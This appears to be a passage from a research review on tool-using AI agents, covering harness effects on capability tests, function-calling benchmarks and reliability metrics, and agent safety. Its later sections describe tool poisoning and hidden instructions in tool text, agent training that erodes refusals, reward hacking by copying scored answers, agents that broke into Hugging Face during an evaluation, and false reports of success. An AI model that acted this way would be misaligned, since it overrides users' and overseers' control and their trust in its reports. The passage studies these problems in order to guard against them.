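Other recent work finds smaller effects. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested a minor change to an agent's prompt. The change raised average scores in all four ARC-AGI-3 setups, at a higher cost, but made little difference on command-line tasks. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), where agents have to fine-tune other models, most models did better in their own company's harness than in an open-source one. Claude Opus 4.5 was the exception, scoring 17.1% in its own company's harness and 17.3% in the open-source one.

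Training may also make some of this software unnecessary. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) hypothesises that reinforcement learning inside a coding agent teaches a model to plan, recover from errors and decide when to stop, which earlier harnesses had to organise. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) offers some support from small puzzles, where a large enough model could learn to match and then outperform a smaller model combined with a search procedure.

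### Capabilities added after release

Fine-tuning requires either the model's weights or a training service from its developer, but anyone who can run a model and write its prompt can add a tool by describing it in the prompt. They can do this months after the developer finished testing the model.

A developer that hosts its own model still has some control. The tool's description, the calls and the results all pass through its servers, and Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers monitor this traffic and block risky enhancements. But the tool may run on the customer's computer, and the developer can't tell from a description what it really does. If people can download the model's weights, even this monitoring is impossible. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites outside data that put open models only four to eight months behind closed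 ones.

A capability test before release therefore measures the model with the tools and harness that the testers happened to use. Davidson and colleagues recommend that testers use the best enhancements available and treat the result as a lower bound. Suppose a test of some dangerous skill set its limit at 30%, and the model behaved as Sol did on the public games. The model would score 13.3% with the official harness, well below the limit, but changing two settings would raise its score above 30%.

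Giving a model every available tool may not show the most it can do. Extra tools sometimes lower scores, as *Help or Hurdle?* found with MCP, so testers need to try several combinations and keep the best result. Even that result may understate the model's upper limit, because testers can't include tools that haven't been built yet.

To allow for future improvements, Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer, so that protective measures start below the dangerous level of capability. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a threshold as reached if the model passed half of the tasks. It is hard to decide how large the buffer should be when estimates of the gain from one set of tools range from nothing to more than 20. Davidson and colleagues think developers might need a smaller buffer if they keep monitoring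 how people use the model.

### What official guidance says about testing with tools

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explicitly includes tools in its guidance on testing models. Its safety chapter applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a legal category for models that could cause large-scale harm. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires companies that sign to use test methods that are at least state of the art at bringing out a model's abilities. The methods must also match both the model's expected use and the capabilities of people who might misuse it. Examples include adapting the tools, the scaffolding (the software that organises the model's work), the prompts and the fine-tuning.

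Matching the people who might misuse a model is a hard standard to meet, because testers have to guess which tools those people could get or build. The code partly allows for later changes by treating evaluation as part of a model's entire lifecycle. A company can respond to a worrying new result by restricting a model it hosts, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Tools can also affect which models the rules cover. According to the European Commission's guidance on agents, a model's autonomy or tool use can decide whether it is classified as a systemic risk. This partly addresses Davidson and colleagues' 2023 warning that rules based only on large training runs would miss cheap improvements made afterwards.

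The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists access to external tools among the ways to improve a model after training, and calls for tests at the upper limit of a model's abilities. Wang, Arbeid and colleagues at the institute announced a bounty programme for new tests, and offered to license outside developers' agent software if it improved models' performance on the relevant tasks.

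## How often do tool-using models get it right?

Recent models write the right tool call most of the time when requests are short and clearly worded. They do worse when no available tool fits the request, and they often fail a task that they completed on an earlier attempt. Someone who asks an agent to rebook a flight needs to know how often it will succeed, but a capability test measures the most that a model can do with its tools.

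### Six kinds of mistake

An agent with a forecast tool, a tool for past weather and an email tool can go wrong in at least six ways.

| Mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| Needless call | The user asks what "precipitation" means, and the model requests a forecast. |
| Missing call | The user asks for Friday's temperature in Shanghai, and the model makes one up. |
| Wrong tool | The model looks up last Friday's weather instead. |
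| Wrong arguments | On a Tuesday, it requests the forecast for 4 days ahead instead of 3. |
| Misread result | The service returns a high of 18 and a low of 11, and the model reports a high of 11. |
| False report of success | The user wants the forecast by email, and the model claims to have sent it without calling the email tool. |

These mistakes are unintentional, and one reply can contain several. For example, a model that invents a temperature and attributes it to the forecast service has both skipped a call and reported one it never made.

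Sometimes the model should ask the user a question instead of calling a tool or answering, such as when the user hasn't named a needed city. Hu and colleagues describe When2Call, a benchmark in which a model must choose between calling a tool, asking a follow-up question and doing without the tool.

### What the Berkeley leaderboard checks

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the most widely used test of whether a model writes correct calls. In the basic version, the model writes a call from a request and some function descriptions. Software parses the call into a syntax tree, as in the Gorilla tests, and compares it with the accepted answers. The comparison allows differences in argument order and formatting but is strict about types (*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, 2026). So `forecast_weather(n=3, city="Shanghai")`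 should pass, while `forecast_weather("Shanghai", "3")` should fail because the quotation marks make the number text.

The testing software doesn't have to run the functions, so this method works for thousands of them. But because the model gets no results to read, these tests can't detect whether it would misread one or falsely report success.

Experts wrote the non-live requests, and users contributed the live ones. In the irrelevance cases, none of the functions fits the request, and the model passes only by making no call. The multi-turn cases are conversations in which earlier calls affect later ones. Version 4 adds tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to format, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the benchmark.

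*TOUMAII* (2026), a paper on training data for tool calls, gives detailed version 4 results from November 2026. They compare Granite 4.1 3B, a small IBM model, before and after training on pairs of better and worse responses. The last column shows the range across four separate sets of 50,000 examples.

| Test | Granite before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Live single-turn requests | 76.5 | 77.4–77.8 |
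| Multi-turn conversations | 23.0 | 20.6–21.9 |
| Multi-turn, with a function missing | 20.0 | 14.5–17.5 |
| Memory | 33.6 | 33.3–35.7 |
| Irrelevance | 76.0 | 65.8–69.2 |
| Overall | 37.8 | 36.6–37.6 |

Granite got about three-quarters of the live requests right but fewer than a quarter of the multi-turn conversations. A model can score nearly perfectly on the non-live set and still fail the multi-turn categories (*Agent-Reflex*, 2026). The scoring is also strict, since a turn fails at once if the model produces no readable call, whatever else it writes (*PROOF-Gen*, 2026).

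Patil and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models excelled at single-turn tool calls but still struggled with memory, long tasks and decisions that depend on changing circumstances.

Training made Granite about one point better at live requests but 7 to 10 points worse at declining to call a function when none fits, which the irrelevance score measures. Preference training doesn't always have this effect, since training on four sets from a different dataset left the irrelevance score between 75.0% and 77.9%. But *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports a similar trade-off from fine-tuning another small model. That model's multi-turn score rose from 21.9% to 26.6%, while its irrelevance score fell from 88.8% to 75.0% on non-live requests and from 81.1% to 74.4% on live ones.

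An irrelevance score can also mislead on its own, because a model that rarely produces a usable call will pass many irrelevance cases by accident. In the same study, a version trained on raw data gained 7 points on non-live irrelevance but lost 57 points on the non-live requests that needed a call.

Training can also make models better at noticing when a function they need is missing. *PROOF-Gen* raised Gemma 4 E4B's score on such cases from 0% to 15.6% and Qwen3-4B's from 11.7% to 31.7%, although the test had only 60 of them.

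### Native function calling or a prompt?

The leaderboard accepts both native function calling, where the model replies in a call format it learned in training, and prompting, where the prompt describes the format in ordinary text. A model may score lower with prompting because it chooses the wrong function, or only because it misplaces a bracket.

Chen, Chen and Kong (2026), in *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, studied prompts that seemed to improve a model's function calling. To separate the effects of formatting from those of skill, they converted the calls to a standard form, rescored them, and compared the prompts with others that dealt only with format. They attribute several of the apparent gains to a better match with the expected format rather than to a skill that would transfer to other tasks.

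*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) tested 14 models that August on 309 single-turn requests from version 4, with calls written either in JSON or as program code. JSON averaged 78.6% and code 77.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. But JSON led by 14 points on non-live requests for several calls at once, and code led by 10 points on live requests that offered several functions to choose from. Much of JSON's lead came from three OpenAI models that encoded line breaks incorrectly in their code. A model's score in one category can therefore reflect the format as much as its choice of tool. Both formats differ from plain prompting, so these figures don't show how much native function calling helps.

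### A simulated customer with a written policy

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, tested whole conversations rather than single calls. They worked at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. Their benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline, and a typical task goes like this:

1. A language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer. Its private instructions say who the customer is, what they want and what they prefer.
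2. The agent talks to the customer, follows a written policy, and uses tools to look things up in a database or change it.
3. When the customer ends the conversation, software compares the database with the one correct final state. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed.

In one task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. To pass, the agent must return the bottle, make no other change to the database, and mention both 54.04 and 41.64.

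The tools enforce some of the policy. For example, they reject a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules appear only in the policy text. For instance, the agent has to work out how many bags an airline customer must pay for, which depends on their membership tier and cabin class. The booking tool doesn't check the number.

Checking the final state catches a false report of success, because the database shows whether the agent returned the bottle. It also lets the agent look things up in any order. But an agent can still pass if it breaks the policy by returning the bottle without asking the customer to confirm.

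### Succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent can repeat a success. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \middle/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

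The lower coefficient counts the ways to choose $k$ attempts from all $n$, and the upper one counts the choices that contain only successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts and $k$ is 8. There are 45 ways to choose 8 attempts, and 9 of them exclude the failed attempt, so the estimate for that task is 9/45, or 0.2.

Coding benchmarks often instead report pass@k, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts. This metric suits a programmer who can test several solutions and keep one that works. But a customer usually gets one attempt, and a company needs the same request to work for every customer.

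The next table shows three agents that each succeed in 90% of attempts on average.

| True success rates | pass^8 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 on every task | 0.9⁸ = 0.43 |
| 1.0 on half the tasks, 0.8 on the other half | (1 + 0.8⁸)/2 = 0.58 |
| 1.0 on nine-tenths of the tasks, 0 on the rest | 0.90 |

For a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when the model is equally likely to succeed at every task. It is higher when failures are concentrated in a few tasks, which a company could identify and send to a human.

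In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at the same task, was about 25%. If its success rate had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so GPT-4o must have handled some tasks reliably and failed others most of the time. On the airline tasks, it succeeded in about 35% of attempts.

### Newer results and faulty tasks

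Scores have risen a lot since then. Sierra puts the best text models with reasoning at about 85% for a single attempt, naming Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. An average of 85% is compatible with a pass^8 anywhere from 0.27 to 0.85, so a company can't tell from it how often the same request will work when repeated.

Voice agents are catching up. The best one completed 30% of tasks in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026. Sierra found that failures often began at the identity check, where an agent misheard a name or email address and the later steps then failed too.

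Sierra extended the benchmark in June 2025 with τ²-bench, which added a telecom domain. In that domain, both the customer and the agent can use tools (*MUA-RL*, 2025), so the agent has to guide the customer through some of the steps. In March 2026, τ³-bench added voice and a banking domain. According to Sierra, the banking agent has to search 698 documents, and the average task needs information from 18.6 of them.

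Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a results page for the benchmark, warns that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. Agents score significantly higher on the other 26, so some of their apparent mistakes came from faulty tasks. Sierra included many corrections in τ³-bench, so new scores are hard to compare with old ones.

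### Does reasoning make tool hallucination worse?

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to reason makes it more likely to hallucinate tools. They chose 296 tools, had ChatGPT write requests that only the matching tool could answer, then withheld that tool. The model had no tools in one test and one irrelevant tool in the other, such as a calculator for a weather question. The right response was to admit that it couldn't help. A language model judged whether the answer was a hallucination.

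They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on synthetic tool tasks using GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. One version had to write out its reasoning before each call, and the other made calls directly. The data, rewards and settings were otherwise the same.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucinated with no tools (%) | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool (%) | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
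| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained to call directly | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason first | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| Reasoning version, with a warning in the prompt | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| Reasoning version, after preference training | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the rise in hallucination is associated with the reasoning step more than with reinforcement learning in general. But the reasoning version also learned much more from its training, as measured by its reward. Some of the extra hallucination could come from a stronger tendency to call tools, regardless of what caused that tendency.

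That habit can't be the whole explanation, because hallucination also rose when the model trained only on school maths problems, without tools. During the tool training, the model's ability to follow instructions hardly changed, and its score on part of the Berkeley multi-turn test rose from 13.6% to 23.5%. An ordinary test of tool calling would therefore have shown an improvement, despite the rise in hallucination.

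Qwen3 models allow a cleaner comparison because users can switch their reasoning on or off without changing the weights. With an irrelevant tool, turning reasoning on raised the 8B model's hallucination rate from 36.2% to 56.8% and the 32B model's from 46.6% to 50.7%. With no tools, the 8B model's rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.4%, or about four more requests out of 296. The choice of model made a bigger difference in that condition, since the older Qwen2.5 had a rate of 34.8% even without reasoning.

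Warning the model in the prompt not to use tools that weren't provided had little effect. Yin and colleagues got better results with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. The preferred response called the tool when it was available and said so when it was missing. DPO removed much of the added hallucination but also nearly half of the gain in reward.

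Yin and colleagues write that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility", which is too strong a conclusion from two remedies on one model. They didn't try adding tasks with missing tools to the reinforcement learning. The ToolRL results also show that reinforcement learning can make a model better or worse at declining.

### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured whether agents behave consistently, handle small changes and predict their own failures. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on the 26 valid airline tasks in τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, files and code. Accuracy rose steadily over this period, but overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

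Each agent attempted every task five times to test its consistency. A task's score is the square of the difference between the agent's success rate and its failure rate, and the average over all tasks is the agent's outcome consistency. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a true success rate of 0.9 on every task would have an outcome consistency of (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64, while one with a rate of 1.0 on half the tasks and 0.8 on the other half would have 0.68.

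Scores were modest for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same types of action on each attempt but in a different order. On Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a leaderboard for the same tasks, the most consistent agent has an accuracy of 83.1% and an outcome consistency of 0.77. Another agent has 80.8% accuracy but a consistency of only 0.65, lower than the 0.69 of an agent with 32.1% accuracy. The less accurate agent is more consistent because it usually fails the same tasks.

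The formula could therefore explain part of why consistency lags behind accuracy. If an agent improves from one success in ten to five in ten on every task, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, although it has become more useful. Rabanser and colleagues reply to a related objection, that a capable enough model will automatically be reliable. They agree that this is true at perfect accuracy, but current agents are far from it. Below perfect accuracy, two equally accurate agents can differ greatly in how predictable their failures are.

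The robustness tests involved rewording requests, changing the format of tools and data, and simulating faults such as timeouts. Rewording had the largest effect. It clearly lowered several models' scores on GAIA, perhaps because a slightly different reading of a question can start a completely different search. Format changes and faults made little difference to most models.

The fault test may have been too easy, however. The software selected 20% of calls for a fault, but the published pseudocode shows it retrying those calls up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. An error would then reach the model in only about 2% of calls.

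Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence that they had succeeded, from 0 to 100, after each task. A well-calibrated agent succeeds in about 80% of the tasks that it rates at 80. Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Claude. On τ-bench, though, every agent was still overconfident, and most agents' ratings barely separated successes from failures. If such an agent reports that it completed a booking correctly, that is little evidence that it did, so the company using it needs to check the booking.

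The study used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each. Given how much a harness can change a score, other harnesses might produce different reliability results.

### Training, prompt or neither?

Researchers can trace a mistake to training if it becomes more common when they change only the weights. The best evidence is for needless calls and invented tools. Reinforcement learning made these mistakes far more common in Qwen2.5-7B, and fine-tuning did the same on the irrelevance cases in two of the studies above. Adding a warning to the prompt barely helped, so a developer who finds this problem may need a different model or further training.

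Changing the prompt more often reduces wrong arguments and wrong choices of tool. Sample calls helped models with complicated arguments in Anthropic's tests. Renaming tools or crowding the prompt can lower a model's accuracy even when its weights stay the same. Training still matters because it determines how well a model handles an unclear tool description.

Misread tool results and false reports of success are harder to trace to a cause. Tests of single calls don't cover these errors, and a check of the final state shows that an agent failed but not where it went wrong. Some failures come from outside the model's weights and the prompt, for example from a broken service or a wrong answer key.

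A model's results also vary by chance. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) ran small open models on 800 multi-turn conversations from the Berkeley benchmark, with almost all the randomness in token choice switched off. Between two equivalent runs of the same model, 22 to 147 conversations switched between pass and fail. Processing requests in batches can slightly alter the calculations, and a long chain of reasoning can amplify the difference. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel out, so a model's total score can look stable while many individual results change. If a developer edits a tool description and a conversation that had failed then passes, the developer can't tell from that one run whether the edit helped.

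## Can a tool-using model be trusted to stay within bounds?

An agent can use every tool correctly and still do harm, such as by sending a customer's records to someone who has no right to them. Sometimes the user wants the harmful result, and the agent should refuse. At other times the user wants something harmless, but the agent reads text during the task that causes it to do harm.

Whether a model refuses a harmful request depends mainly on its weights. Developers train chat models to refuse such requests, but further training in tool use can make them less likely to do so. Misleading text affects a model through its context. The model receives the developer's rules, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that format forces it to follow instructions in some parts and treat the rest only as information.

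### What agent training does to refusals

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on recordings of harmless tasks. Three open models learned to operate websites and, separately, to solve tasks by writing code, while two closed models learned only the coding. The researchers then gave the models harmful tasks, such as illegal file sharing. The table shows percentages before and after fine-tuning.

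| Model | Ordinary web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks refused | Harmful code tasks completed | Harmful code tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 → 22 | 24 → 62 | 32 → 8 | 43 → 66 | 15 → 3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 5 → 17 | 27 → 54 | 3 → 5 | 63 → 72 | 14 → 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 → 7 | 14 → 57 | 3 → 13 | 58 → 86 | 6 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | not tested | not tested | not tested | 30 → 42 | 40 → 37 |
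| Gemini 2.0 Flash | not tested | not tested | not tested | 50 → 78 | 20 → 3 |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after training, partly because it had become more skilled, and a model that can barely operate a website can't do much damage with one. On the web tasks, GLM and Qwen refused slightly more often after training, so lost refusals can't explain their extra harm, although Hahm and colleagues describe lower refusal rates as a consistent result. Llama shows a clearer loss of refusals, from 20 of 63 web tasks to 5.

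Llama's coding results also point to a real loss of caution. Its success on ordinary coding tasks was 71.8% both before and after training, yet it completed far more of the harmful ones. (Another table in the paper gives 84.3% after training, so skill may have played some part here too.)

Training seems to remove refusals by changing how the reply begins. All of the original Llama's refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot". The training recordings always show the model carrying out the task, and after training the most probable opening words were ones that started the task. The ToolBench models in an earlier section similarly learned to always call a tool.

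### Search training that leaves the refusals standing

Reinforcement learning can do damage that an ordinary refusal test misses. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 and a small Llama model to answer harmless factual questions by searching, with a reward based on the answer and its format. They then gave the models harmful requests, and another model scored the refusals and search queries from 0 to 100.

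The refusal scores stayed within a point of their values before training. Qwen often turned a request about laundering money into a search for the legal consequences of doing so. But Llama wrote harmful queries in 57.1% of cases with web search, even though its refusal score was above 96.

Qwen's safe searches depended on the model starting to refuse before it searched. When the models had to search first, the trained ones often made several harmful searches in a row, while the original models more often reworded the request into a safer query and stopped. The search safety score fell by up to 69.6%, but it is unclear whether this is the gap between the trained and original models, as the introduction says, or the drop when a trained model has to search first, as the results section says.

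Yang and colleagues attribute the damage to the reward. Queries that closely match the user's question tend to find the answer, so training favours them, but when the request is harmful, a closely matching query is harmful too. Over 200 training steps, the models answered more questions correctly while their search safety on this test declined. The pattern held for two training algorithms and all four models, but each configuration ran only once, and search was the only tool.

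### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Most safety training and testing concerns what a model writes to the user. Several studies from 2026 examine whether a model that refuses a request in text also avoids carrying it out through tool calls.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave them to five open models with and without tools. Software checked each call for forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data or leaving out a required approval. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of the requests in chat, but 52% of those refused requests led to an unsafe call when it had tools. For Command R7B, which refused 67% in chat, the figure was 10%.

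Command R7B looks safer mainly because it rarely used tools. It made a tool call on just 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The versions with tools also named the tools to use, which complicates the comparison with chat. Some of the unsafe calls may be due to this wording rather than to the presence of the tools.

A model can even make a forbidden tool call and then refuse the request in its final reply. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models of the time on mock tools in six fields, including medicine and employment. With a neutral prompt, GPT-5.2 did this in 21% of attempts, and the other five models did so in 2% to 8%.

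These cases are less contradictory than they sound. Cartagena and Teixeira judged only the reply that came after all the tool calls, so a model may have read private data in a file and then declined to pass it on. Declining at that point protects the data if the tool only reads files, but it doesn't help if the tool has already sent a payment. The requests were also unusually hard, since five of the seven in each field used techniques for getting around refusals.

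Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of attempts with the neutral prompt, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. However, Claude made no calls in 74% of its attempts. Among attempts with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden ones only 11% to 24% of the time. So Claude's advantage came mostly from making no calls, which is a reasonable response to a harmful request but doesn't show that it can tell a permitted call from a forbidden one.

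A model can still give harmful replies when it doesn't use its tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested seven small open models with a tool that fetched web pages. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 8% of harmful requests, the lowest share of the seven, but it often answered from memory instead, and 67% of its replies overall were harmful. A test that counted only tool calls would have ranked it the safest, even though three of the other models gave harmful replies less than two-thirds as often.

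### Descriptions that promote a tool

A model that learns about its tools from descriptions depends on those descriptions being accurate. With MCP, they often come from an outside company that wants people to use its service.

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how far a supplier could exploit this. They took requests from the Berkeley leaderboard that needed one tool and added a copy of that tool, identical except for an edited description. They ran each request twice, reversing the order of the tools the second time, because order strongly affected which one a model used. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool listed first in 80.2% of cases and the other in 13.6%.

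Promotional wording had an effect of similar size. After one short addition, GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited tool in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 66.9% and 8.5%. With several edits combined, both models used the edited tool more than 11 times as often as the original. Across ten models, the most effective kind of edit produced a split of 81.8% to 7.3% in favor of the edited tool.

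The user lost nothing in this experiment because the two tools did the same thing. In practice, the better-promoted tool might be slower, more expensive or worse at protecting personal data. Honest improvements to a description can also lead models to choose a tool more often. Both models somewhat preferred a tool whose description included a usage example, so a developer can't assume that every popular description is manipulative.

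A model's preference for one tool over another comes from its weights. Some edits to tool descriptions that worked well on GPT-4.1 hardly affected Qwen, although both models read the same words. Training a model to rely on descriptions and ignore names, as Hammer's developers did, makes it better at using unfamiliar tools, but it could give whoever writes the descriptions more influence.

### Instructions hidden in tool text

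A malicious supplier can go further and hide instructions in a tool's description, which is known as tool poisoning. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark of such attacks, distinguishes them from instructions hidden in a tool's results, which can mislead a model only after the tool has run. A poisoned description affects the model earlier, when it is deciding what to do. It can put the user at risk even if the malicious tool is never called, because the harness puts every tool's description in the context.

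The benchmark has about 1,300 cases built on 45 real MCP servers and 353 real tools. The most vulnerable of 20 agents, based on OpenAI's o1-mini, carried out the hidden instructions in up to 72.8% of cases, according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026). Even the agent that refused most often, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused less than 3% of the time. The attacks it didn't refuse did not necessarily succeed, since an agent can also fail to carry out an attack for other reasons, such as botching a call.

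*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) adds that more capable models were often easier to exploit on this benchmark, possibly because they are better at following all kinds of instructions, including those they should ignore. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

Many remote MCP servers don't check who is connecting to them. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) cites a survey of 7,973 such servers in which 40.55% had no authentication.

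A model whose knowledge of its tools is in its weights, such as Toolformer, has no tool descriptions to poison. It would still be exposed to bad training data, and it still reads the results of its calls, which can do harm without containing any instructions. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models plausible but false results from a web search, a code executor and another language model. The models accepted the false search results 68.0% of the time on average, and false results often led them to give wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly without tools. In some cases, a model's written reasoning questioned the result and included the correct answer.

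How often bad search results mislead a model also depends on its harness. *SafeSearch* (2025), an automated safety test for search agents, tested GPT-4.1 mini in three harnesses. Unreliable web pages misled it in 90.5% of cases when a fixed procedure did the searching, 77.8% when the model called the search tool itself, and 57.4% in a harness designed for longer research. Much of the drop from 77.8% to 57.4% came from searching more often. With the number of searches held equal, the simpler tool-calling harness could be safer.

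### Cheating for reward

In reinforcement learning, a model can also learn to break rules that the reward doesn't check. Suppose the program that scores the Shanghai forecast keeps the right temperature in a file that the model can open. The model gets the same reward for copying the temperature from the file as for calling the weather service, so training makes both behaviors more likely.

Cheating can make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR scored the model's cheating, and METR didn't consider the figures robust. They also don't show why Sol cheated, which might be because past rewards encouraged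 it or because the task instructions left room for it.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation suggested that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

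A deployed model's behavior depends on its tool-use training and on the instructions and tool descriptions in its prompt, so neither incident alone can show which of these caused it. There is more reason to suspect reinforcement learning in the July incident, because the agents seem to have been targeting the scoring system.

To find the cause, investigators would have to change one thing at a time. They could give the same prompt and tools to a version of the model from before its reinforcement learning, and then give the final version different instructions. Even these tests might not identify a single cause. In the search experiments by Yang and colleagues, much of the damage from training appeared only with a particular kind of prompt. Access also matters, because an agent with no route to the internet can't break into another company's systems, whatever its training or prompt.

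### Changing the prompt

The quickest remedy is to add safety instructions to the prompt. Cartagena and Teixeira tested this by adding a few sentences telling the model to check that each action was authorised. In a third condition, they encouraged the model to use its tools freely. The table shows the percentage of attempts without a forbidden call.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety instructions | Encouragement to use tools |
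|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

Safety instructions helped every model, and GPT-5.2 gained 42 points without additional training. But this sensitivity to prompts is also a weakness, because a developer who adds a line encouraging tool use, perhaps to fix missing calls, can lose more points than safety instructions add. DeepSeek was the exception: it made fewer calls when encouraged to make more, and Cartagena and Teixeira couldn't explain why.

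Results for open models vary just as widely. In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, safety instructions reduced how often models made an unsafe call despite refusing the request, from 25% to 3% of refusals for Gemma 3 27B but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. Nawal and colleagues tried a warning in the prompt, a more restrictive tool description, and both together. These reduced the rate of harmful calls by an average of 14.2 percentage points, but even with both, the models still made the call for 6% to 72% of harmful requests.

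A developer can correct a poisoned description at the source, because the problem is the text itself. *Weighing the Envelope* describes a proposal called TRUSTDESC, which generates a new description from the tool's code instead of using the supplier's. This could also catch innocent errors, such as a description that wasn't updated when a weather service changed its numbering. However, it requires access to the code, which a company running a remote service may not provide.

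### Changing the weights

Training a model to refuse harmful requests in text can also reduce its harmful tool calls, but not reliably. Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with normal answers. None of the examples included a tool call. The training worked in three models. Mistral-Nemo's rate of harmful calls dropped by 61.5 percentage points, Hermes-3's by 54.8 and Llama-3.1-8B's by 19.6, and all three still made at least 94.9% of the harmless calls. The same training impaired tool use in the other four. Two stopped using the tool for harmless requests, one used it less, and one repeated fragments of tool calls. Each model had only one training run, so another run might succeed or fail on different models.

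Developers can also protect refusals while they train the tool use. Yang and colleagues compared a model's internal state when it began harmful and harmless searches, and took the average difference as a direction $\hat{d}$. During reinforcement learning they subtracted a penalty from the reward for the task:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda \max(0, \hat{h} \cdot \hat{d})$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the internal state of a frozen copy of the original model after reading the text up to the start of a search. The penalty grows as $\hat{h}$ gets closer to the harmful direction, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Because the copy never changes, the model can reduce the penalty only by writing something different.

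The penalty restored search safety to its level before reinforcement learning, with little loss of accuracy and about 0.3% more computation. It needed no harmful training questions. But the original level wasn't high. In another of the study's tests on harmful requests, the original Qwen scored 36.1 out of 100 for search safety and the original Llama 27.6. Yang and colleagues tested the penalty only against the technique they had used to reveal the problem, so a different technique might still get past it.

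A second paper called *SafeSearch* (2025) takes a related approach, rewarding search agents for being both safe and useful. However, *COMPASS* (2026) points out that this method's scoring of intermediate steps covers only search queries and misses the risks of other actions.

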